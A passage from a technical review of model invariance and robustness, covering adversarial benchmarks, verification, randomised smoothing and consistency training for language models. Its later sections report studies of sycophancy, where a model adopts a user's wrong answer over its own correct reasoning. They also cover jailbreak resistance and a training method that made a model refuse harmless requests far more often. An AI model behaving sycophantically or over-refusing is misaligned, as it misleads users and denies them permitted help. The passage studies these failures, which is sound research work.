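Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a ratio of about 10. The images that the standard network confidently assigned to a class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and most of them looked like random noise to people. For larger images with 150,528 numbers, a standard network's ratio exceeded 130,000, while that of photographs was about 20. CLIP gave similar results, and its ratio was as high for a string of meaningless letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

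They argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every image. If a flat set with d dimensions is placed at random in a space with D dimensions, a random image can match some point of the set in d directions but usually differs in the other D − d. Each of these adds about 1/6 to the squared distance, for a total of roughly (D − d)/6. For D = 3,072, this is about 509 if d is 20, but only 2 if d is 3,060. A bounded set is farther away because the matching point may lie beyond its edge. In their simulation with ellipsoids, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rose.

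If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and those manifolds should lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks and found both patterns. Even so, the most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. In a few of these networks' classes, with ratios between 80 and 140, sampled images were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer. The researchers conclude that networks can't become truly robust until their perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as natural images.

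The correlation is good evidence that dimension and robustness are related, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, since adversarial training could affect both. The method also partly links the two measured quantities, because it starts each sample from random noise and adjusts it until the network is confident. If a small adjustment is enough, the samples keep nearly all the variety of the noise and so automatically have a high ratio. The 90% confidence threshold is another problem. Standard networks often exceed 95% confidence on photographs, but robust ones typically give 60% to 70% even when they are right. The measured set for robust networks therefore leaves out many ordinary photographs that they classify correctly, which may account for some of the difference in dimension. Salvatore and colleagues suggest extending the idea to language models but did not test this.

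### Measured robustness on standard benchmarks

Most published robustness figures for CIFAR-10 allow each colour value to change by up to 8/255. Under such changes, networks with standard training classify about 0% of the images correctly. A network from 2018 classified about 47% correctly in its developers' own tests. The best network that Zhang and Evans considered in 2021 reached 66%, and one from 2023 in the study by Salvatore and colleagues reached 71.07%. A record-setting network from 2024 reached 73.71%.

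All these figures are upper limits, because the benchmarks use a fixed set of automated searches for errors and a stronger search could find more. Only a certificate can rule out errors that every search has missed.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, its robust networks had between 27% and 64% accuracy under changes of 8/255, and between 82% and 94% on unchanged images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they had between 16% and 54% under the same changes. The 64% is below the 71.07% above, so these ranges don't show the best available results. On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, no robust network matched an ordinary one with the same architecture, and those compared directly scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower. Under a straight-line limit of 0.5, some robust networks did about as well on unchanged images as an ordinary one.

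### What more data and computation have bought

The study behind the 73.71% record found that robustness improves with larger networks and more training data. It also estimated that accuracy under these changes would level off near 90%, partly because some altered images also confuse people. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as evidence that scaling up current adversarial training is very inefficient, and describes robustness as unsolved even on CIFAR-10.

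Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on visible changes, such as blur, changes of artistic style and geometric masks laid over a photograph. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The researchers measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had originally classified correctly. This failure rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

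Going from 1.2 million training images to 22 billion lowers the expected failure rate from about 36% to 23%, according to the formula for data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so some of this drop may be due to model size. The quality of the data mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. In a separate test with masks, six people were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, while most of the models compared with them did much worse.

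Another approach is to spend more computation on each answer. McDonald and colleagues cite earlier tests by Zaremba and colleagues in which altered images caused errors 46% of the time in o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. With the most reasoning tested, the error rate was still 39%. McDonald and colleagues found that extra computation helped much more if a model had already received some adversarial training. One open model gained little from longer reasoning until they made its image-processing part more robust. They suggest that reasoning helps only when the altered images are similar enough to something in the training data, because otherwise the model can't represent them well enough to reason about them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

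### Robustness to one kind of change and to others

Training a network against a few kinds of change may not protect it against the rest. One reason, which applies even to small changes, is that limits based on different measures of size allow different changes. A limit of 8/255 per colour value allows all 3,072 values to change by that much at once, a straight-line distance of 1.74. A straight-line limit of 0.5 forbids that change but allows a single value to move by half its range, about 16 times as far as the first limit permits. A network trained under either limit is therefore not trained on some of the changes that the other allows.

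*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved over time, but the models did worse than random guessing under the worst attack. As with data augmentation, a model can do well on average and still fail under one kind of change. Because this account is second-hand and some of the attacks were strong, the result doesn't show that protection against one kind of attack never carries over to others.

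Zimmerli and colleagues further trained three copies of ResNet-50 on photographs partly covered by masks made of coloured geometric patterns. The networks' new robustness carried over to masks with different shapes but not to masks with different colours. People would see a new colour as the same kind of change, but the networks' training had not prepared them for it. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, a network trained on one kind of visual noise fell to chance level on another.

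## Guarantees by proof or by design

The argument against certifying an invariance from a finite number of cases applies to a tester who knows only the model's answers. An engineer who designs the model or can read its weights knows more, sometimes enough to prove the invariance.

### Averaging and standard forms

Suppose the irrelevant changes form a finite group G, and let f be any function that outputs a number. Define a new function:

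F(x) = the average of f(g(x)) over every change g in G.

For any change h in G, F(h(x)) is the average of f(g(h(x))) over every g in G. As g varies over G, applying h and then g gives each change in G exactly once, so F(h(x)) and F(x) average the same values, and F is invariant.

A second method uses a program c that maps every member of a variant set to the same member, called the set's standard form. Let F(x) = f(c(x)). Then F(h(x)) = F(x), because c(h(x)) = c(x). Neither proof depends on the training data, and f could even be an untrained network.

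In the shoe example, switching a surface feature on or off twice restores the original request, so the 1,048,576 combinations of switches form a group. Averaging takes 1,048,576 evaluations per request, while standardising takes only one, after a program has removed all 20 features. Likewise, a list of 100 items has about 9 × 10^157 possible orders, far too many to average over, but a program can sort the list and evaluate f once. Standard forms also don't require a group, which makes them more useful for text.

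If the model gives the wrong deadline for the plain request, standardising makes it give the same wrong deadline for every variant. A simple precaution is to standardise the request, generate 11 fixed variants of the standard form and take a majority vote of the model's answers. The result is still exactly invariant, because every variant of the request leads to the same 11 inputs. If the model is right on 99% of the variants and the developer chose the 11 at random, the probability that the majority is wrong is less than one in two billion.

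The proof covers only the changes that c removes. If c deletes "thanks" but not "thx", the guarantee doesn't extend to "thx". Converting inputs to a standard form can also make a model less stable in other ways. Suppose c rotates each picture so that its brightest side is at the top. If two sides are almost equally bright, changing one pixel may rotate the picture by 90 degrees before it reaches f.

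### Equivariant layers

Designers can also build an invariance into a network's layers. A layer is equivariant to a change if changing its input just produces a matching change in its output. A convolutional layer, for example, applies the same filter at every position, so when an object moves three pixels to the right, the map of the filter's responses does too. A stack of such layers is also equivariant. If the last step adds up the responses at all positions, the total doesn't depend on where the object is.

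A designer can keep quarter-turns of an image from changing a network's output by applying every filter in four orientations and summing the responses over all positions and orientations. A quarter-turn of the image turns the response maps and swaps the four orientations, which leaves the sum unchanged. Cohen and Welling introduced networks of this kind in 2016.

*Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (Jansson, Maydanskiy and colleagues, 2020) proves that standardising halfway through an ordinary network, by turning or resizing its response maps, generally fails. Suppose one filter detects the letter W and another detects M. Turning a picture of a W upside down makes the M filter respond. Turning the response maps back moves the response to the right place but leaves it in the M map. Changes of size cause another problem, because a filter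 that just covers a small object can't cover an enlarged one. Turning or resizing the input image instead avoids both problems, provided the program knows how far to turn or resize it.

### Shifts of a single pixel

Convolutional networks can be sensitive to small shifts in their input, although engineers often assumed that the architecture prevented this. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) placed 200 photographs in a larger frame and moved them one pixel at a time. For about 28% of the photographs, a one-pixel shift moved the correct class into or out of a network's top five predictions. The two newer networks they tested were more accurate than the oldest but less stable.

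The cause is subsampling. To save computation, many networks keep only some positions in a response map, such as every second one. Suppose the responses in a row are 0, 5, 0, 0 and the network keeps the second and fourth. Their total is 5. After a shift of one position, the responses are 0, 0, 5, 0, and the total at the kept positions is 0. One of the networks subsampled by a combined factor of 45 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expected exact invariance for only one in 2,025 shifts. They estimated that training that network to be completely invariant to shifts through data augmentation would take 2,025 copies of every training image.

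They pointed out that blurring before subsampling would help. If the network first averages each response with its right-hand neighbour, the kept values in the example add up to 2.5 before and after the shift. They also warned that blurring might reduce accuracy. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added blurring to standard networks and found that they became more stable and more accurate. Blurring doesn't make a whole network exactly invariant, though, because the non-linear steps between layers create new sharp detail.

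Chaman and Dokmanić (2021), in *Truly Shift-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the invariance exact by keeping whichever set of positions has the strongest responses, which amounts to using a standard form inside the network. In the example, the network would keep the second and fourth positions before the shift and the first and third after it, so the total is 5 both times. The proof assumes that pixels shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so it doesn't cover the movement of a real camera, which brings new pixels into view.

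### Two notations for a robot's commands

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) studies a variant set with only two members. A world model predicts what will happen after a robot acts. If a robot's elbow is at 40 degrees, an engineer can write the same command as "move to 50 degrees" or "move by 10 degrees". Given the current position, either version can be computed from the other.

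They trained a small network on the first notation, then gave it the same commands in the second. On one dataset, it had to pick which of 32 actions led to a given outcome. Its accuracy fell from 53% in the first notation to 15% in the second, compared with 3% for guessing. Increasing the training examples from 150 to 1,200 improved its predictions in the first notation but did not bring its predictions in the two notations closer together.

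With two notations, averaging takes only two evaluations. But this network predicts a direction in a space of image features, and the average of conflicting directions can be worse than any of them. Karim and Chlon give an example of three predictions that score 1, −0.9 and −0.9, where 1 means the right direction and −1 the opposite one. Their average, rescaled to the usual length, scores −1.

They therefore averaged the training loss over both notations instead, a form of data augmentation. Accuracy rose to 40% in the second notation but fell to 44% in the first. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions raised the lowest agreement on any test case from 0.78 to 0.995, where 1 is perfect, but did little to improve average accuracy. Karim and Chlon describe this as turning usual agreement into a guarantee, but they measured agreement on 384 test cases, so a new command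 could still produce a larger disagreement.

A standard form would give exact invariance here. The robot's software could add the current position to every relative command and pass only absolute commands to the model. Any fixed choice of notation would work, even if, as Karim and Chlon object, neither is the natural standard. But the software must be able to identify which notation it has received. Otherwise it can't average the outputs either, because it can't compute the other version of the command. The number 10, for example, could be a target or an offset, which are different movements.

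### Proofs about a network's weights

Formal verification can sometimes prove that a network has an invariance that wasn't built in. The user specifies a set of inputs and a property, such as "every image within 2/255 of this one gets the label *dog*". A program called a verifier tries to prove the property from the network's weights or find a counterexample. A proof guarantees that the property holds for every input in the set, even if the set is infinite.

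Many of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z). A unit is "off" when z is negative and "on" when it is positive. If the state of every unit were fixed, the whole network would be an affine function, like the one that 21 tests settled in the shoe example, and linear programming, a standard method, could check the property quickly. But n units have up to 2^n patterns of on and off, which is about 2 × 10^90 for a network with 300 units.

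The solver in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids trying most of these patterns. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them as it goes. It considers "on" and "off" separately only when it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that it often doesn't. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), the solver could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods. Katz and colleagues applied it to a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions.

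They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network could also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One is deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other.

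The full network has one such unit for each condition, plus the term x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x. For x between 0 and 1, this term is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of these parts, which is zero if the inputs satisfy every condition and positive otherwise. Proving that the output is always positive is therefore the same as proving that no assignment satisfies every condition.

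Most current verifiers compute bounds on a network's output. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two upper bounds gives 2, although the total never exceeds 1. That bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. If the verifier treats positive and negative x separately, one unit outputs 0 in each case and the bound drops to 1. Verifiers keep splitting the problem until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out.

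### The reach of current verifiers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. In the main track, the best one settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters, but size is a poor measure of difficulty because some problems about the largest network let only one pixel change. The problems were also chosen partly to suit the verifiers and the time limits, so the 94% success rate is weak evidence of how verifiers would perform on other networks.

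Certified accuracy is easier to interpret. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier can prove that no permitted change alters the network's answer. The table gives this share as a percentage for three networks trained to make proofs easier. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

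| Images and permitted change per colour value | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

For changes of 8/255, the certified accuracy is about half the 73.71% that the record network reached against automated attacks. The two figures come from different networks, but the gap suggests that requiring a proof currently lowers accuracy a lot, even on small photographs.

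A proof can also cover changes that aren't defined by a limit on how much each pixel varies. One group of problems attaches a digit classifier to a generative model that slants digits, so a proof covers every slant the generative model can produce, but not real slanted handwriting that it can't reproduce. Another group covers camera movements, but some of the permitted movements are only a hundredth of a millimetre.

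A new specification language lets users describe two copies of the same network, so an engineer can ask a verifier to prove that f(t(x)) = f(x) for every x in a region without knowing the correct answer for any of them.

A few verification problems cover every state a system can be in. In one group, a network with a few thousand parameters marks the states of a simple control system as safe or unsafe. The verifier has to prove that every state marked safe obeys the safety rules, and that one step later the system will still be in a state marked safe. If both hold, a system that starts in a state marked safe remains safe indefinitely. The guarantee holds for every state within the stated limits, as long as the equations in the proof describe the real system correctly.

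Verifiers can have bugs too. The competition's winner gave one incorrect result, and another verifier gave 94, including invalid counterexamples. The organisers could recognise a false proof only if another verifier found a valid counterexample, so they may have missed some false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and rounding can change the answer when an output is close to the boundary between two answers. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

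### Proofs about text and language models

One group of problems in the competition concerns sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the smallest box that contains all these lists.

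The proof covers infinitely many points but not every rewording, because a new rewording may fall outside the box. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning. The classifier has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the much larger model that produced the numbers.

Transformers are difficult to verify directly. The competition's image transformers had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and each colour value could change by only 1/255. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model by current standards, has about 40,000 times as many parameters. Researchers are working on verifying larger models, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, on methods for large GPT models. The language-model certificates described earlier, from *Lumos* and Nazeri and colleagues, are weaker.

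### Randomised smoothing

A large network can have a worst-case guarantee without anyone analysing its weights. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return after random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s, is added to every colour value.

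Suppose f returns class A with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of this function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Then g returns A for every image within a straight-line distance of

R = s Φ⁻¹(p).

To see why, suppose an adversary moves the image by a distance r in some direction:

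1. The adversary's best case is a classifier f that returns A as rarely as possible after the move, given that it returned A with probability p before. Since f must return other classes with probability 1 − p before the move, they do the most damage where the move increases the probability of the noisy image most, which is farthest along the direction of the move.
2. This worst f returns A exactly when the noise along that direction is below s Φ⁻¹(p).
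3. The move adds r to the position along that direction. The probability of A therefore falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s).
4. This is above 1/2 as long as r is less than s Φ⁻¹(p), so A is still the most common class.

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius, because the classifier in step 2 would fail just beyond this one.

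The exact value of p is unknown, but random samples give a lower bound. If the model assigns class A to all n noisy copies, then p is at least 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning used for clean test records. The table gives the resulting radius.

| Noisy copies, all classified as A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 s |
| 1,000 | 2.46 s |
| 10,000 | 3.20 s |
| 100,000 | 3.81 s |
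| 1,000,000 | 4.35 s |

A hundred thousand samples therefore limit the radius to about 3.8 s, even if f returns A for every possible input.

### Why a finite sample is enough

The guarantee covers all inputs near x, even though the samples include only a tiny part of them, because smoothing limits how fast the output can change. If p(x) is the probability of class A at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can fall by at most 1/s for each unit of distance, whatever f is. Another class can't win until this value reaches zero, which takes a distance of at least s Φ⁻¹(p).

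The original classifier f could still fail on any untested input, but one such failure barely affects g, which depends on an average over all the noise. The tester can treat f as a black box but knows how g was built, so the premise that test results are the only evidence about the model is false for g.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. To classify an input, a program also has to estimate g from samples, and it abstains if the vote is too close. The ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 samples and on 1% when it used 10,000.

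Cohen and colleagues applied the method to full-size ImageNet photographs, which other certification methods could not handle at the time. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the best noise level at each radius.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. A radius of 1.0 allows one colour value to change by its full range, or 1,000 values to change by 8/255 each. Later papers such as *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) still use a similar procedure.

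### High dimensions, rotations and words

Smoothing is much less effective against the common limit of 8/255 on every colour value. A full-size photograph has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of 12.2. A guarantee at that distance, using 100,000 samples, would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the range of the colour values. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the minimum is 0.46.

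Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels would reduce the noise from 3.2 to 0.46 and leave a picture the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Higher resolution therefore need not make the problem worse, but noise of 0.46 still hides much of a small picture. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that no other kind of noise avoids growing with the number of pixels if the certificate has to work for every base classifier.

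Rotations are easier because an angle is a single number. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) applies random rotations instead of changing each pixel separately. If the random angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and f returns the same class 99% of the time, the formula gives a radius of about 23 degrees. The proof requires two successive rotations to equal one rotation by the total angle. Digital images satisfy this only approximately, because rotating them involves estimating new pixel values, so the certificate must allow for that error.

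For text, a program can repeatedly hide most of the words at random, run f on the rest, and take the majority answer. Suppose a request has 20 words and f receives five at a time. If somebody replaces one word, the replacement appears in only 25% of the possible selections. If f originally gave the winning answer for 90% of the selections, it must still give that answer for at least 65%, so the vote can't change. Replacing two words would affect 45% of the selections, so the original answer would be guaranteed for only 45%, which is less than a majority.

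This certificate covers every possible replacement of one word, including replacements that change the correct answer. If a customer writes "sale" instead of "shop" and the correct deadline falls from 30 days to 14, a certified model must still give the same answer. A program that swaps words only for listed synonyms gives a narrower guarantee, which depends on the quality of the list.

### Changes that nobody can define

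None of these methods applies to a change that nobody can specify precisely in a program, such as a move to another hospital or the many ways a customer might bury a question in a long email.

A program could standardise the emails by extracting the question from each one. The answer would then be invariant to everything the program removes. But a program that can find the question in any email would probably be a language model itself, and if an added irrelevant paragraph made it extract a different question, the final answer could change too.

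## Language models and irrelevant changes to a prompt

Nobody can prove that a language model ignores every irrelevant change to a prompt, so developers measure how much its answers depend on features that should not matter and train it to depend on them less.

### Early measurements

Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capitalization and the separators between fields. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues took school arithmetic problems and added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, for example that a few of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points.

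Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. When they asked it which of two texts was better and then swapped the order of the texts, it changed its choice 51% of the time. It chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested that answer. It chose a wrong answer 14 points more often when the prompt included an irrelevant fact about that answer, such as the position of its first letter in the alphabet.

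### Sensitivity that comes from scoring

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the way testers score answers. In a common method for multiple-choice questions, the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything. But a model that would have written "The correct answer is B" may assign almost no probability to a bare "B", so a change of format can alter the score even if the written answer would have stayed the same.

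Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models on these questions also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On graduate-level science questions, however, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

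This is good evidence that crude scoring exaggerated how much benchmark results depend on the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the models' answers are invariant, because individual answers can change while the average stays stable, as in the earlier example of 100 requests and 100 rewordings.

Hua and colleagues' data contain many such changes. They had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all correct or all incorrect. Hua and colleagues present this as a high rate of agreement, but for the other 27%, some templates led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. Checking errors could account for part of the 27%, but that figure also leaves out questions that the model got wrong in several different ways, which are also failures of invariance.

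A scoring problem in a benchmark can also be a problem in a product. If the shoe company's software searches replies for a number followed by "days", it will miss a correct reply of "two weeks".

### A user's opinion and newer models

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) measured it in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model chose it 14% of the time. Without a suggestion, the model got 9.7% of questions wrong, so it would have chosen that same answer about 3% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over three wrong options. The user's suggestion therefore accounts for roughly 11 percentage points.

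Reasoning before answering does not remove the problem. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that reason first. The models chose the wrong answer suggested in the prompt between 10.9% and 18.1% of the time. In one case, a user attributed a wrong answer about lung cancer to a leading expert. Qwen3-8B's reasoning included the relevant medical study and the right answer, but its final answer was the one attributed to the expert.

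*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent and describes current models as highly sensitive to wording and formatting. It relies on Sclar and colleagues' work for the effect of formatting on test results, but that work is weak support for a claim about current models. The models that Irpan, Han and their colleagues tested are also smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the strongest models may have different error rates.

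### Training a model on its own answers

Consistency training uses a model's answer to a clean prompt, one without the irrelevant feature, to teach it how to answer a changed prompt. The simplest version matches outputs:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add an irrelevant feature to the question, such as "I think it's B".
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the changed question.

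This is data augmentation in which the model supplies its own labels, so nobody has to know the correct answers. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so it was correct in some training examples. If every suggestion were wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and its answers would still depend on the user's opinion.

Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activations. They trained the model to reduce the average of

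‖h(changed prompt, current weights) − h(clean prompt, original weights)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, where h is the list of activations at one token and layer. To check that this could work, they first copied the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the changed one. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

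### Gains and costs on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues applied both methods to sycophancy and, separately, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as percentages.

| Test | Before training | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the suggested wrong answer | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
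| Accuracy without a suggestion | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Answered harmful requests, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Answered harmful requests, WildguardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Answered harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Answered harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Matching outputs reduced sycophancy a little and harmful answers a great deal. But the model also refused 27% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, up from 2%. This is a form of over-invariance, since the model treats harmless requests like the harmful ones they resemble. The increase in refusals is probably much smaller for ordinary users, because these harmless requests were chosen for looking harmful. The two sets are also small, with only about 100 requests each. Irpan and colleagues also found milder settings that caused fewer refusals but gave less protection.

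Matching activations had no clear effect on Gemini's sycophancy and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. It worked much better on four smaller Gemma models, which avoided the suggested answer 11 to 15 points more often and mostly kept or slightly improved their accuracy.

The sycophancy test used new questions from a different benchmark, but it changed the prompts in the same way as training, by having the user suggest an answer. The jailbreak tests combined kinds of jailbreak used in training with new ones, and Irpan and colleagues did not report the results separately. The drop from 67.8% to 2.9% therefore doesn't show how well the protection extends to new kinds of jailbreak.

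### Training on the model's current answers

In the output-matching method, the recorded answers are fixed before training begins. Han and colleagues argue that this encourages a model to memorise the surface features of its training examples. In their on-policy method, the model answers the changed prompt itself at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, then scores each token of that answer. For a given token, the training signal is

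log p(token | changed prompt, current model) − log p(token | clean prompt, original model).

For example, suppose a user suggests option C, and the current model gives "C" a probability of 0.6. If the frozen copy gives "C" a probability of 0.1 without the suggestion, the difference in log probability is ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. If both probabilities are the same, the signal is zero. The model therefore gets corrections for mistakes it is making at that point in training.

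Averaged over the three models, on-policy training reduced the rate of choosing the suggested wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on recorded answers reduced it to 11.2%. After on-policy training, each model gave the same answer with and without the suggestion on more than 88% of questions. The remaining failures are still far too common for a strong statistical guarantee.

The on-policy method also did less harm to general ability. Sycophancy training on recorded answers lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on three general tests, while the on-policy method kept them within about 7 points of the original. The on-policy method takes more computation, however, because the model has to generate new answers throughout training.

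The sycophancy test used 2,000 new questions in the same format as the training questions, again with a user suggesting an answer. Every suggestion was wrong in both the training and the test data, so a model could do well either by ignoring suggestions or by learning to avoid the suggested option. Including some correct suggestions in the test would help to distinguish these two behaviors.

Han and colleagues also trained the models to resist jailbreaks. On 100 new harmful requests in the same format as the training data, models trained with either method gave almost no harmful answers. The researchers then trained another language model to search for prompts that would defeat each protected model. About 1% of its attempts succeeded against the on-policy models. The paper gives conflicting figures for the older method, but its results for individual models imply a success rate of about 5%.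 This test is harder because the attacker can adapt to the model, and the attacker may have found kinds of change that were absent from the training data. But the success rates don't show how many attempts were of a new kind, and a stronger search might find more failures.

### Kinds of change that training left out

Chua and colleagues ran what is still the clearest test of whether training against one kind of change helps with others. They trained GPT-3.5 with suggested answers as the only kind of change, then tested it on eight other kinds of bias, using questions from tasks that were also not in the training data. In the table, lower numbers are better. Most show how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer because of the change. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two texts, they show how often the model changed its answer. The control model had extra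 training on its own answers to clean prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model must explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
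| Black squares mark the answers in examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Earlier bets in the prompt all turned out as expected | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two texts | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained kinds | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average over the untrained kinds fell by 37%, but it also fell by 12% for the control, so not all of the improvement came from learning to ignore suggestions. Almost none of the improvement transferred to the order of two texts. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because a change of order adds no text for the model to ignore. They saw no obvious pattern in the other differences, which makes it hard to predict how well the training would work on a ninth kind.

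When Chua and colleagues worded the suggestion in only one way during training, the average over the untrained kinds of change fell by just 20%. More varied training examples of one kind of change can therefore help with other kinds.

Even perfect results on eight kinds of irrelevant change that the model was not trained on would be only weak evidence about other kinds. The eight are not a random sample of all kinds, and even if they were, the model could still fail on up to 31% of kinds, at 95% confidence.

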